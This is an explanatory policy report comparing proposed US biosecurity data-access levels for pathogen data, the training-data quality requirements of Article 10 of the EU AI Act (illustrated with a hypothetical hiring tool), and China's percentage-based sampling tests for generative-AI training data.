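The experiments support some parts of the scale better than others. Both developers removed viral genomes or proteins, which belong mainly at BDL-1. The strictest controls are for functional data, because Bloomfield and colleagues assume that cells and organisms are too complex for a model to predict a virus's behaviour from its genes alone. They concede that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses function, and that the levels would need revision if models could learn enough this way. A direct test of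 the assumption would compare models trained with and without functional data, as EvolutionaryScale did for viral proteins.

### Objections and replies

A great deal of virus data is already public and can't be recalled. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and would apply the rules only to new data, so their case depends on how much the new data adds. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, an earlier paper that Pannu and Bloomfield also worked on, describes the lack of functional data as a remaining barrier to more capable models, whereas sequences and structures have been collected successfully. If so, controls on future functional data could still make a difference. The argument is much weaker for BDL-1, because a developer who can't get this year's virus genomes can use those from earlier years.

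Other critics doubt that a model needs pathogen data at all. According to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, some experts note that design methods often rely on unrelated or widely accessible data. The results for ESM3 and Evo 2 are evidence against this as a general claim, but it may still hold for some methods or for larger models. Pannu herself says that, until developers tried it, it was reasonable to wonder whether a model could make up for a small gap in its data.

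The objection that access controls would slow research is harder to dismiss. The World Health Organization (WHO) considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the levels to early 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of the new virus openly on 10 January, and vaccine designers were using it, along with studies of how the virus enters cells, well before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Many of those studies might have been at BDL-3 or BDL-4. Even the genome would have been at BDL-1, which requires users to have at least an account.

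Bloomfield and colleagues would make an exception for this by lifting restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 no one knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak was, so an expert board would have had to decide before it had the evidence. A better rule might keep data on any newly discovered human virus open until the board decides otherwise, though some of the most sensitive data would then be public before anyone had assessed it.

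An exception for the new virus would also not cover research on its relatives. Pannu points out that vaccine designers knew which protein to target in 2020 because of earlier work on the first SARS virus. In a future outbreak, researchers might need approval to access comparable work. Approved virologists would already have it, but researchers who switched to the problem when the outbreak began, as many did in 2020, would have to apply.

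Researchers also have career incentives to release their work openly. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written from the point of view of an academic who sits on promotion committees, observes that universities have only recently begun to reward open software releases, and that most would give little credit for a release with managed access. The remark concerns AI tools, but it applies equally to datasets. Bloomfield and colleagues hope that shared platforms with standardised data would give scientists something in return for accepting restrictions. They also want Congress to fund the platforms, since small laboratories could not afford to build them.

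Restricting a kind of data in one country achieves little if another country publishes it. RAND (2026), an American research institute, recommends nine layers of protection against biological attacks that use AI, three of which limit access to dangerous information and tools, and warns that several of the nine lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that their scheme can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Pannu is hopeful about this. In Pannu's view, a pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a state because the state could not easily protect its own people, so China has as much reason as the United States to keep such data from small groups and lone attackers.

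### Judging content instead of counting operations

Grading avoids most of the calculations that the US thresholds require. No one has to decide whether a dataset is "primarily" biological, choose a tokeniser or add up the compute of several models. A restricted dataset stays restricted even if a developer mixes it with a trillion tokens of English text. A dataset can also be classified once for all the models later trained on it.

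The results can be the reverse of those under a compute threshold. The larger version of Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice Treasury's biological threshold. But its developers left out the viruses that infect eukaryotes, so its training data would be at BDL-0 even if it were all new. Now take a model with 100 million parameters, trained on 1 billion tokens of BDL-4 data:

6 × 10^8 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP

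This is less than a hundred-thousandth of the lower threshold in Executive Order 14110, yet the developer would need advance screening and a secure environment.

A drawback of grading data by risk is that someone has to understand the data. An accountant can check chip hours, but only a virologist can tell whether a set of measurements reveals how a virus spreads. A compute threshold also applies to just a few large developers, who know roughly how much compute they will use. Data grading would involve every laboratory that studies the viruses in question, including many with no interest in AI.

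Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the rules might depend partly on the quantity of data, which would exempt a laboratory that measures three variants of a virus rather than thirty thousand. The board would then have to choose a unit, such as sequences, letters or measurements, and prevent researchers from evading the rules by splitting a large dataset into small ones.

A regulator could grade data and models together. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes a January 2026 report by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for NTI, a non-profit security organisation. The report sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels. One example of a high-risk tool is a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with functional data, so the type of data helps determine how the developer should treat the model.

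### Government action in 2026

No government appears to have adopted the biosecurity data levels. In March, Pannu called them a new concept that she and her colleagues hoped policymakers would take up. The Trump administration has mainly been interested in using more data. Its Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets.

The US law closest to these proposals is section 245 of the defence act that also contained the COINS Act. Under the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 245*, the Secretary of Defense has until 18 December 2026 to set requirements for biological data from research that the department funds entirely. The requirements must include "tiered levels of cybersecurity safeguards and access controls", but their main purpose is to have the data stored in a form that AI developers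 can use.

Under Section 245, the Secretary may decide which datasets to cover by their type, size, sensitivity or amount of federal funding, and must give guidance on indicators of quality such as completeness. Any one of these criteria is enough, so the department could cover every dataset above a certain size without considering how dangerous the data is. The department must also provide for exceptions, which may include data that affects national security. The most sensitive datasets could therefore be exempt from the tiers, presumably because other security rules would apply to them.

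Tiered access has some support beyond defence research. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026), a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, proposes a managed access framework for American biological data, partly because researchers struggle to combine data from separate collections. Existing policy is compatible with this. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) explains that federal guidance on where to deposit publicly funded research data favours openness but allows sensitive data to be protected at a level that matches its sensitivity.

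## The EU quality standard for high-risk systems

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets a quality standard for the data used to build high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, mark exams or assess people's credit. The standard is meant to keep these systems from learning the wrong things, whereas biosecurity data levels would restrict data from which a model could learn too much.

A system is high-risk because of its use, not the quality or size of its dataset, so a hiring tool trained on 500 applications has to meet the same standard as one trained on 5 million.

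### What Article 10 requires

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, covers data for training, validation (comparing and tuning versions of a model during development) and testing. If a system doesn't learn from data, for example if programmers wrote its scoring rules by hand, only the test data has to comply.

Paragraph 2 concerns the developer's methods. The developer needs appropriate practices for:

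- design choices, the collection of the data and its origin
- preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and updating
- stating what it assumes the data measures
- assessing whether enough suitable data is available
- looking for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and reducing them
- identifying gaps that prevent compliance and working out how to fill them

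The amount of data therefore matters under Article 10 too, but the developer decides how much is enough.

Paragraph 3 requires datasets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. A developer can meet these requirements with several datasets together, so one may fill the gaps in another. Paragraph 4 requires the data to suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

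A recital in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* applies the same standard to the labels used in supervised learning. Labels are often the weakest part of a dataset because someone had to decide what each one should be.

The developer of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance before putting the tool on the market. National authorities can check the documentation afterwards.

### From "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

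The European Commission's 2021 proposal required datasets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", with no qualification. Hardly any real dataset could meet that standard, and a developer could not have proved that a dataset met it without checking every record. A dataset of 50,000 records could still contain about 370 errors even if a random sample of 400 records contained none.

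Legislators softened the wording in stages. Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, quotes one of the later drafts.

| Version | Representativeness | Errors | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | "representative" | "free of errors" | "complete" |
| Later draft | "sufficiently representative" | "appropriately vetted for errors" | As complete as possible |
| Final Act | "sufficiently representative" | Free of errors "to the best extent possible" | Complete "to the best extent possible" |

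The later draft was weaker than the final Act in one respect. A developer could vet its data, leave in the errors it found, and still meet the draft's vetting requirement. The final wording requires the developer to correct those errors if it can.

The European Commission's summary of Article 10 still describes the required datasets as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The summary is not legally binding, but a developer who read only the summary would think the 2021 standard had been kept.

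### A hiring tool trained on 50,000 applications

Suppose a developer wants to sell a tool that ranks applicants for customer service jobs. The developer trains it on 50,000 past applications to a Dutch retailer, each labelled by whether the retailer's recruiters invited the applicant to an interview.

The developer must first state what it assumes the data measures. It presumably treats an invitation as a sign that the applicant was suitable, but invitations also reflect the recruiters' habits and prejudices. Performance after a year in the job might be a better label, but the retailer has that only for people it hired. If it hired 2,000, the label would be missing for 96 per cent of the applications, and cleaning the data could not supply it.

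To judge whether the data is representative, the developer needs a population to compare it with. Suppose 10 per cent of the past applicants in the dataset were aged 50 or over. The figure is 18 per cent among applicants to the employers who will use the tool, and 30 per cent among everyone qualified for the jobs. Paragraph 3 refers to the people on whom the system will be used, which favours the 18 per cent. But if employers' past behaviour has discouraged older people from applying, the 30 per cent may be the fairer comparison. The dataset contains 5,000 older applicants, whereas a dataset of the same size would need 9,000 to match the first population or 15,000 to match the second. The Act doesn't specify whether 5,000 is "sufficiently" representative, though it may well be enough for the tool to learn from.

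A dataset can also match the population exactly and still contain too few people from a small group. If 0.2 per cent of applicants are returning from a career break of more than ten years, a proportional dataset of 50,000 applicants has only 100 of them. If 5 of those 100 have the wrong label, the developer can conclude only that the error rate for such applicants in general is between about 2 and 11 per cent. The developer might do better to collect extra applications from this group, even though the dataset would then be less proportional.

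If the developer also sells the tool in Poland, paragraph 4 becomes relevant. Dutch applications contain few Polish diplomas, so the tool may rank people with Polish diplomas lower merely because it had too few examples to learn from.

**Estimating the label error rate.** The developer draws a random sample of 400 applications and asks experienced recruiters to judge each one again, using written criteria and without seeing the original label. They disagree with 20 of the labels, which gives an estimated error rate of 20/400, or 5 per cent. The simplest formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval is:

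p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the estimated error rate and n is the sample size. The result is 5 per cent plus or minus 2.1 percentage points. Wilson's method, which is more reliable when errors are rare, gives a range of 3.3 to 7.6 per cent, so probably between roughly 1,600 and 3,800 of the 50,000 labels are wrong. To narrow the margin to plus or minus 1 percentage point, the recruiters would have to check about 1,800 applications.

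The average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 40 of the 400 sampled applicants were aged 50 or over, and 10 of the 20 errors concerned them. Their error rate is then 25 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for everyone else. If most of those 10 errors are cases in which the retailer rejected a suitable applicant, the tool will learn to reject such applicants too.

The estimate also depends on what counts as an error. If the label only records whether the retailer sent an invitation, it is correct whenever the retailer's files are accurate, even if the decision was prejudiced. If the label is supposed to record suitability, the developer needs people to judge suitability again, and they may share the original recruiters' prejudices.

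Then the developer has to decide how far to go in correcting the labels. At five minutes per application, checking the sample takes about 33 hours. Checking all 50,000 takes about 4,200 hours, or two and a half years of work for one person. A large company could do that, so it is "possible" in the ordinary sense. It is unclear whether the Act requires it or allows the developer to weigh the effort against the benefit.

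The requirements can also conflict. Suppose 4,000 applications have no school grades, mostly because the applicants went to school abroad. Deleting these applications would make the dataset more complete but less representative.

The bias check continues after the developer sells the first version. Paragraph 2 particularly emphasizes cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If employers choose whom to invite from the top of the tool's ranking, and the developer trains the next version on those invitations, that version will learn partly from the earlier version's rankings.

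### What the standards supply

The legislators left most of these details to technical standards. Under the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, if a developer follows a harmonised standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. The presumption applies only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standards are voluntary, but a developer who doesn't use one has to demonstrate compliance itself.

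CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting the standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. Two of its drafts relate directly to Article 10.

The first, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of datasets. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, it defines metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which match the four terms in paragraph 3. With a common metric, developers would calculate error rates in the same way, but they would still have to decide what rate was acceptable unless the final standard sets a limit.

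*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlined the draft as of June 2025. Davenport leads the working group responsible for it. The draft covered datasets from planning and collection through labelling and release to retirement, with separate provisions for deliberately corrupted data. It also required the "semantic independence" of test data, which presumably means that test examples must differ from the training examples in substance. For example, if the same person applied to the retailer twice with slightly different letters, the developer should not train the tool on one application and test it on the other.

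The second draft, prEN 18283, is about bias. Its scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, includes bias that is "unwanted" by the developer and the user "according to their specification of the AI system". This wording is a little worrying, since anti-discrimination law matters most when a company does not mind the bias. The finished standard could still cover other kinds of bias, because the scope uses the word "includes" and refers to the context of the AI Act. In June 2025, two years after the Commission's first request for standards, Davenport's outline had the note "help welcomed" beside the section on measures of bias.

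The ISO/IEC 5259 series of international standards on data quality for machine learning is further along. It includes terminology, measures, management requirements and a process framework. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024), Part 4 applies to organisations of any size and gives guidance on labelling training data. Such guidance could have helped the retailer, since it would have been easier to write the criteria for suitability before the recruiters made 50,000 decisions.

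JTC 21 voted in 2024 to adopt the series directly as European standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). Adoption alone would not create a presumption of conformity. Davis and Schmidt note in *Standardised bias?* (2025) that the Commission has since limited references to other standards, partly to stop the committee from adopting ISO material that conflicts with the Act.

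| Document | Subject | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Under development |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Under development |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Data quality for machine learning | Published as international standards |
| CEN/CLC/TR 18115:2024 | Overview of data governance and quality | Published as a technical report, not a standard |
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management for the AI Act | Published |

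The statuses come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The management standard can help developers organise their checks, but it does not replace the missing dataset standard. The technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), mainly maps existing laws and standards and offers common terminology.

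ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry went well. If the vote is skipped, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a statistician pointed out a flaw in a metric for representativeness during the enquiry, developers might have to use the flawed metric until that next version.

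But progress remains slow. Germany's public enquiry on the companion risk management draft, listed in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), began only on 11 September 2026 and runs for two months.

### Assessment tools

*Dataset Assessment Tools for the AI Act Compliance of High-Risk AI Systems* (Gallese and Falletti, 2025) describes FAnFAIR, a tool that helps developers assess their datasets by combining automated statistical checks with a qualitative assessment of the data's context. Gallese and Falletti argue that researchers have concentrated on the fairness of models and neglected the fairness of the data, and that FAnFAIR's features match the Act's requirements.

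Combining software with human judgement makes sense because software can find the missing grades in the hiring dataset and calculate that 10 per cent of the applicants were aged 50 or over, but a person has to choose the population to compare them with. A match between a tool's features and the Act is only a reason to try the tool. A tester would get better evidence by planting known errors, for instance by reversing 2,500 of the 50,000 labels, and counting how many the tool found and how many correct labels it wrongly flagged.

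Engineering guides are a simpler alternative. *Data quality*, from aai-institute, links techniques such as detecting and handling missing values to the requirements of paragraph 3. It warns that technical measures are fully effective only when combined with organisational ones. Following a guide or scoring highly on FAnFAIR does not give a developer the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

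### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Article 10 was due to apply to hiring tools and most other sensitive uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed it:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

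The European Union cites the late standards as one of its reasons in the Omnibus's preamble. Article 10 will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules.

The new dates also determine which older systems are exempt. Article 10 will apply to a hiring tool put on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus does not define a significant change in design. Retraining the same model on newer job applications might not count, even though the new data could be much worse than the old. A developer with a poor dataset therefore has an incentive to launch before the deadline and avoid major design changes afterwards.

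The Omnibus did not change the wording of paragraphs 2 to 4. Its main change on data concerns the use of sensitive information to detect bias. To find out whether the hiring tool ranks people of a certain ethnic origin lower, the developer needs to know the applicants' ethnic origin. This is one of the "special categories" of personal data that EU law protects most strictly, along with health, religion and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not special categories, so the developer could check for bias against older applicants under the ordinary data protection rules.

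Paragraph 5 of Article 10 used to permit such checks for developers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus moved the permission to a new Article 4a, with these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose
- the developer limits re-use of the data, protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation, and controls and documents access to it
- no other party receives the data or has access to it
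- the developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
- the developer records why it needed the data

The permission now also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems and models. An employer could check the hiring tool on its own applicants. Article 4a does not require this, and the employer would still lack any information that applicants never gave.

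The Commission had proposed allowing the wider group to use sensitive data where "necessary". The EU Council changed this to "strictly necessary" in a draft of March 2026, and the final text keeps that wording. The phrase is hard to turn into a procedure. Davenport's working group had decided not to standardise the old paragraph 5, partly because nobody knew how to standardise "strictly necessary" or "cannot be effectively fulfilled".

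Two of the conditions could hinder good checks. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a developer from giving the data to an outside auditor, who might be more objective. And a developer that deletes the data after correcting a bias will have to collect it again to test the next version.

Article 4a already applies, long before the rest of the standard does. According to the preamble, this is because developers need a lawful way to look for bias while they prepare.

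### Whether the standard is too vague to enforce

A large company faces the same maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems as for breaking those on general-purpose models. Developers can reasonably complain that words like "sufficiently" and "appropriate" give them little idea of how to comply.

Davis and Schmidt argue that the Act leaves difficult questions about values to bodies with mainly technical expertise. These bodies can answer the questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or look for a consensus that may not exist among groups with conflicting interests. Because bias depends so much on context, a standard could also be too vague to be useful or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. The existing European documents on data quality and bias avoid the disagreement about what bias is.

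The main reply is that quality depends on purpose, so legislators could not have put a sensible numerical limit in the Act. A limit of 5 per cent on labelling errors might be tolerable for the hiring tool but disastrous for a tool that detects cancer in scans. Suppose that 10,000 of the 50,000 job applicants were suitable, and that recruiters wrongly labelled 5 per cent of the suitable applicants and 5 per cent of the unsuitable ones. Then 11,500 applicants are labelled "suitable", and 83 per cent of them are. If 1,000 of 100,000 medical scans show cancer and the error rates are the same, 5,900 scans are labelled "cancer", but only 950 of them, or 16 per cent, show it.

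This is a good argument against a single limit for all high-risk systems, but it doesn't rule out limits for particular uses. China has adopted numerical limits for some training data, and a European standard could limit the rate of labelling errors in one type of medical imaging. Davis and Schmidt themselves see advantages in keeping the statute general and leaving the details to bodies that can react faster. They also concede that criticising this arrangement is easier than replacing it.

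In the meantime, authorities will find it easier to enforce the duties on methods than the standard for the data. If the developer of the hiring tool never checked a sample of its labels, or can't name the population it used for comparison, an authority can object without deciding what error rate is acceptable. The authority would have a much harder time acting against a developer that measured an error rate of 5 per cent, corrected the errors it found and documented its reasons for stopping there.

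The standards could make such cases easier by requiring every developer to report the comparison population, the sample size and the error rate for each relevant group. An authority could then compare one hiring tool with another without needing a universal pass mark.

The position is less clear for tools built on general-purpose models. A developer that fine-tunes a language model on the 50,000 applications can examine those applications, but not the trillions of tokens on which the original model was trained. The quality of those tokens is hard to assess even for the company that has them. Article 25(4), as amended by the Omnibus, requires the tool's developer and the model's supplier to agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer needs, but it does not require the supplier to hand over the training data.

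## China's numerical tests for training data

China's regulators have set percentage thresholds for training data, while Article 10 of the EU AI Act leaves developers and future standards to decide how many errors are too many. Under the Chinese tests, a developer should refuse a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and at least 96 per cent of a random sample of the training data should pass a manual check. The tests mostly measure whether content is lawful and politically acceptable.

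### From the Interim Measures to national standards

China's main rules on generative AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 7 requires providers to use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property and personal information. Providers must also take effective measures to improve the quality of their training data and increase its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity, but the article sets no numerical threshold for any of these requirements.

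The numbers came from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its October 2023 draft required developers to blacklist any source with more than 5 per cent illegal or inappropriate content, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The final document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), kept this limit.

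The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued two national standards on 25 April 2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45654, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), covers the whole service, and DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft it. GB/T 45652, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), is a security specification for pre-training and fine-tuning data. The "T" in both numbers means that the standards are recommended and not compulsory in themselves.

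The three documents use the same percentages but apply them differently:

| | TC260-003 | GB/T 45654 | GB/T 45652 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a source above | 5% illegal and unhealthy content | 5% | 5% |
| Manual test | At least 4,000 items from all the data, 96% must pass | At least 4,000 items of each type, 96% | At least 4,000 items from all the data, 96% |
| Automated test | At least 10% of all the data, 98% must pass | At least 10% of each type, 98% | At least 10% of all the data, 98% |
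| Place of the sampling tests | Among the requirements | In an appendix "for reference" | In the main text, under evaluation methods |

A data type here means text, images, audio or video. Suppose images make up 1 per cent of the items in a dataset. A sample of 4,000 items from the whole dataset will contain about 40 images, and the manual test allows 160 failures. Even if every image were illegal, the dataset could pass under TC260-003 and GB/T 45652, but it would fail under GB/T 45654, which tests the images separately.

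### Checking the sources

A developer checks a random sample from each source before collecting the data and another afterwards. If either sample exceeds 5 per cent, the developer should not train on that source. The developer then filters all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) or manual checks. The 96 and 98 per cent tests apply only after this filtering.

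GB/T 45654 defines a source as a domain name, a data provider, an open-source dataset or something similar, so the result can depend on how the data is grouped. A dataset of a million items with 8 per cent illegal content fails, but it passes if its publisher merges it with another million items at 1 per cent, because the combined share is 4.5 per cent. The rule can also exclude usable data. A forum with 10 million posts, 6 per cent of them illegal, cannot be used, although a filter might have saved most of the 9.4 million legal posts.

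None of the documents sets a minimum sample size for checking a source. A developer that checks only 100 items from a source with 7 per cent illegal content has a 29 per cent chance of finding five or fewer illegal items and accepting the source.

GB/T 45652 also requires each source to supply at least 1 per cent of the data of its type, where text in one language counts as a type. If every website is a separate source, a developer could use at most 100 websites for all its Chinese text, which would rule out an ordinary web crawl. The standard's evaluation section instead applies the 1 per cent minimum to each *kind* of source, such as websites, other organisations or users. That version is workable and is probably what the drafters meant.

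### What a sample of 4,000 can show

With 4,000 items, a pass rate of 96 per cent allows 160 failures. The formula used earlier for the hiring tool's labels gives the margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 4,000) ≈ 0.006

The margin of error for a random sample of 4,000 items is about 0.6 percentage points, so a pass rate of exactly 96 per cent in the sample suggests a true rate between 95.4 and 96.6 per cent. A sample of this size is about as precise for a dataset of a trillion items as for one of a million.

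The limit applies to the sample, so a developer near it needs some luck:

| True share of failing items | Chance of passing the manual test |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

The test reliably distinguishes a failure rate of 3.5 per cent from one of 5 per cent, but the documents do not limit how many samples a developer may draw. If the true failure rate is 4.5 per cent, a developer that draws ten samples has an even chance that at least one passes. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to report every sample, or by drawing the sample itself.

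The reviewers' judgement probably matters more than the margin of error. One of the forbidden categories is content that harms the national image, and two people can easily disagree about whether an article does that. If a strict reviewer rejects 5 per cent of the sample and a lenient one rejects 3 per cent, the difference of 2 percentage points is more than three times the margin.

The result also depends on what counts as one item, which none of the documents defines. Suppose a dataset contains one illegal sentence per 100,000 tokens, scattered at random. If the developer cuts the text into items of 1,000 tokens, about 1 per cent of them contain an illegal sentence, and the dataset passes. If the items are 10,000 tokens long, 9.5 per cent of them do, and the dataset fails.

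### Why billions of failing tokens can remain

A small percentage of a very large dataset is still a lot of text. If failing items are as long as the others, a dataset of 1 trillion tokens that just passes the manual test contains:

0.04 × 10^12 = 40 billion failing tokens

That is more than Kaplan and colleagues' entire dataset of 2020. At the 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports for its V4 models, 4 per cent would be 1.28 trillion tokens and even 2 per cent would be 640 billion. (These figures illustrate the limits. They are not estimates of what DeepSeek's data contains.)

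A fixed percentage therefore allows more illegal content in absolute terms as datasets grow. Whether this matters depends on how models learn from rare material. The pass rate also counts every failing item equally, even though some could do more harm than others. Forty billion tokens of pornography scattered across the web may do little harm if the model is later trained not to reproduce it, but far fewer tokens could contain complete instructions for making a weapon.

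GB/T 45654 also requires at least 90 per cent of a model's answers to a bank of test questions to be free of the listed risks. This limit is looser than the one for data, presumably because the questions are chosen to provoke bad answers.

GB/T 45652 also contains a much stricter check than the 96 per cent test. An evaluator draws at least 1,000 items from the pre-processed data, and each one must either be free of illegal and unhealthy information or have a record showing that the developer dealt with it and did not train on it. If 1 per cent of the items contained unrecorded illegal content, the chance of all 1,000 sampled items passing would be about 1 in 23,000. If 0.1 per cent did, the chance would be 37 per cent. If evaluators apply this check literally, the 4 per cent tolerance is almost useless. They may instead let developers remove any unacceptable items found in the sample, but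 then the check provides little information about the rest of the data.

### The automated test

The automated sample is far larger. For a dataset of 1 trillion tokens in items of 1,000 tokens each, a 10 per cent sample is 100 million items. At a 98 per cent pass rate, the margin of error is about 0.003 percentage points, so any serious error will come from the software rather than the sampling.

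TC260 says the keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each risk in the political category and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and that the developer should update it at least once a week. The classifiers must cover all 31 risks, but TC260 sets no minimum accuracy for them and doesn't prohibit a developer from using the same classifier to filter its data and to test it.

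Suppose that 5 per cent of a dataset is illegal and the classifier recognises 60 per cent of the illegal items, with no false alarms. Filtering removes 3 per cent of the dataset and misses 2 per cent, which makes up about 2.1 per cent of what remains. If the developer then runs the test with the same classifier, it finds nothing and the pass rate is 100 per cent. The manual test would give a pass rate of about 97.9 per cent, which is also a pass but is more informative. The manual test is better and takes little work, since one person spending a minute on each item can review 4,000 items in about 67 hours.

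### What counts as quality

An item fails if it contains one of the risks in an appendix to GB/T 45654:

| Category | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Subverting state power, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
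| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy, damaging a reputation |
| Unsuitable for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful content |

The 5 per cent rule mainly concerns the first four categories. Many of these risks would worry a regulator anywhere, but the political ones would not. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) point out in their note to the draft of GB/T 45652, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, that "safety" in this context includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

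These tests mostly do not measure accuracy. A web page claiming that 7 × 8 is 54 would normally pass, because the political category covers false information only if it is also harmful. An accurate report of government corruption might fail for harming the national image. Inaccuracy itself is a listed risk only in the last category, for services such as medical information or psychological counselling, where it is judged against "common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". A million copies of the same lawful advertisement would also pass, though they would teach a model almost nothing.

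Some of the listed risks can't be judged from the text. A reviewer can see that an item is a chapter of a novel but not whether the developer had a licence for it. If reviewers failed every item whose copyright status was uncertain, hardly any web dataset would reach 96 per cent, so they presumably fail only obvious violations.

The four qualities in Article 7 do appear in the standards, but only diversity has numbers attached:

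| Quality | What the standards require | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Assess whether the data is authentic | None |
| Accuracy | Check fine-tuning data for errors; redo inaccurate batches of annotations | None |
| Objectivity | Write annotation rules that promote it | None |
| Diversity | Use several sources for each language and type of data | At least two sources, each with at least 1% |

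Even the diversity rule counts only sources, so two news sites that reprint the same agency reports would satisfy it. Developers who use foreign data must also combine it with a "reasonable" share of domestic data, with no figure given.

The rules for annotations (labels and other information that people or programs add to data) are stricter about illegal or unhealthy content than about inaccuracy. If a spot check finds inaccurate annotations intended to teach the model a task, the developer has to redo that batch, but if it finds illegal or unhealthy content, the developer has to discard the batch. GB/T 45652 recommends, but does not require, that developers set up a way to evaluate the quality of fine-tuning data.

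The narrow definition makes a single limit possible, because the tests apply nearly the same list of forbidden content to every public service, whatever its purpose. A developer can therefore pass them with data that is poor for training, and must find out by other means whether the data produces a capable model.

### The filing procedure

China's filing system gives the tests practical force. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes TC260-003 as the standard for the assessment required by Article 17 of the *Interim Measures*. The introduction to GB/T 45654 lists filing as one of the standard's purposes.

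Under TC260-003, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. The report lists each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with supporting evidence, and the provider submits it when filing. If the provider does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report.

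A provider that misses the 96 per cent threshold can still submit a report, but it must explain why it fell short and either prove that other measures are just as effective or describe how it plans to comply. The report's overall conclusion is then that the provider "partially" meets the requirements. TC260-003 does not specify whether the authorities will accept such a filing, so 96 per cent is not necessarily the minimum for entering the market.

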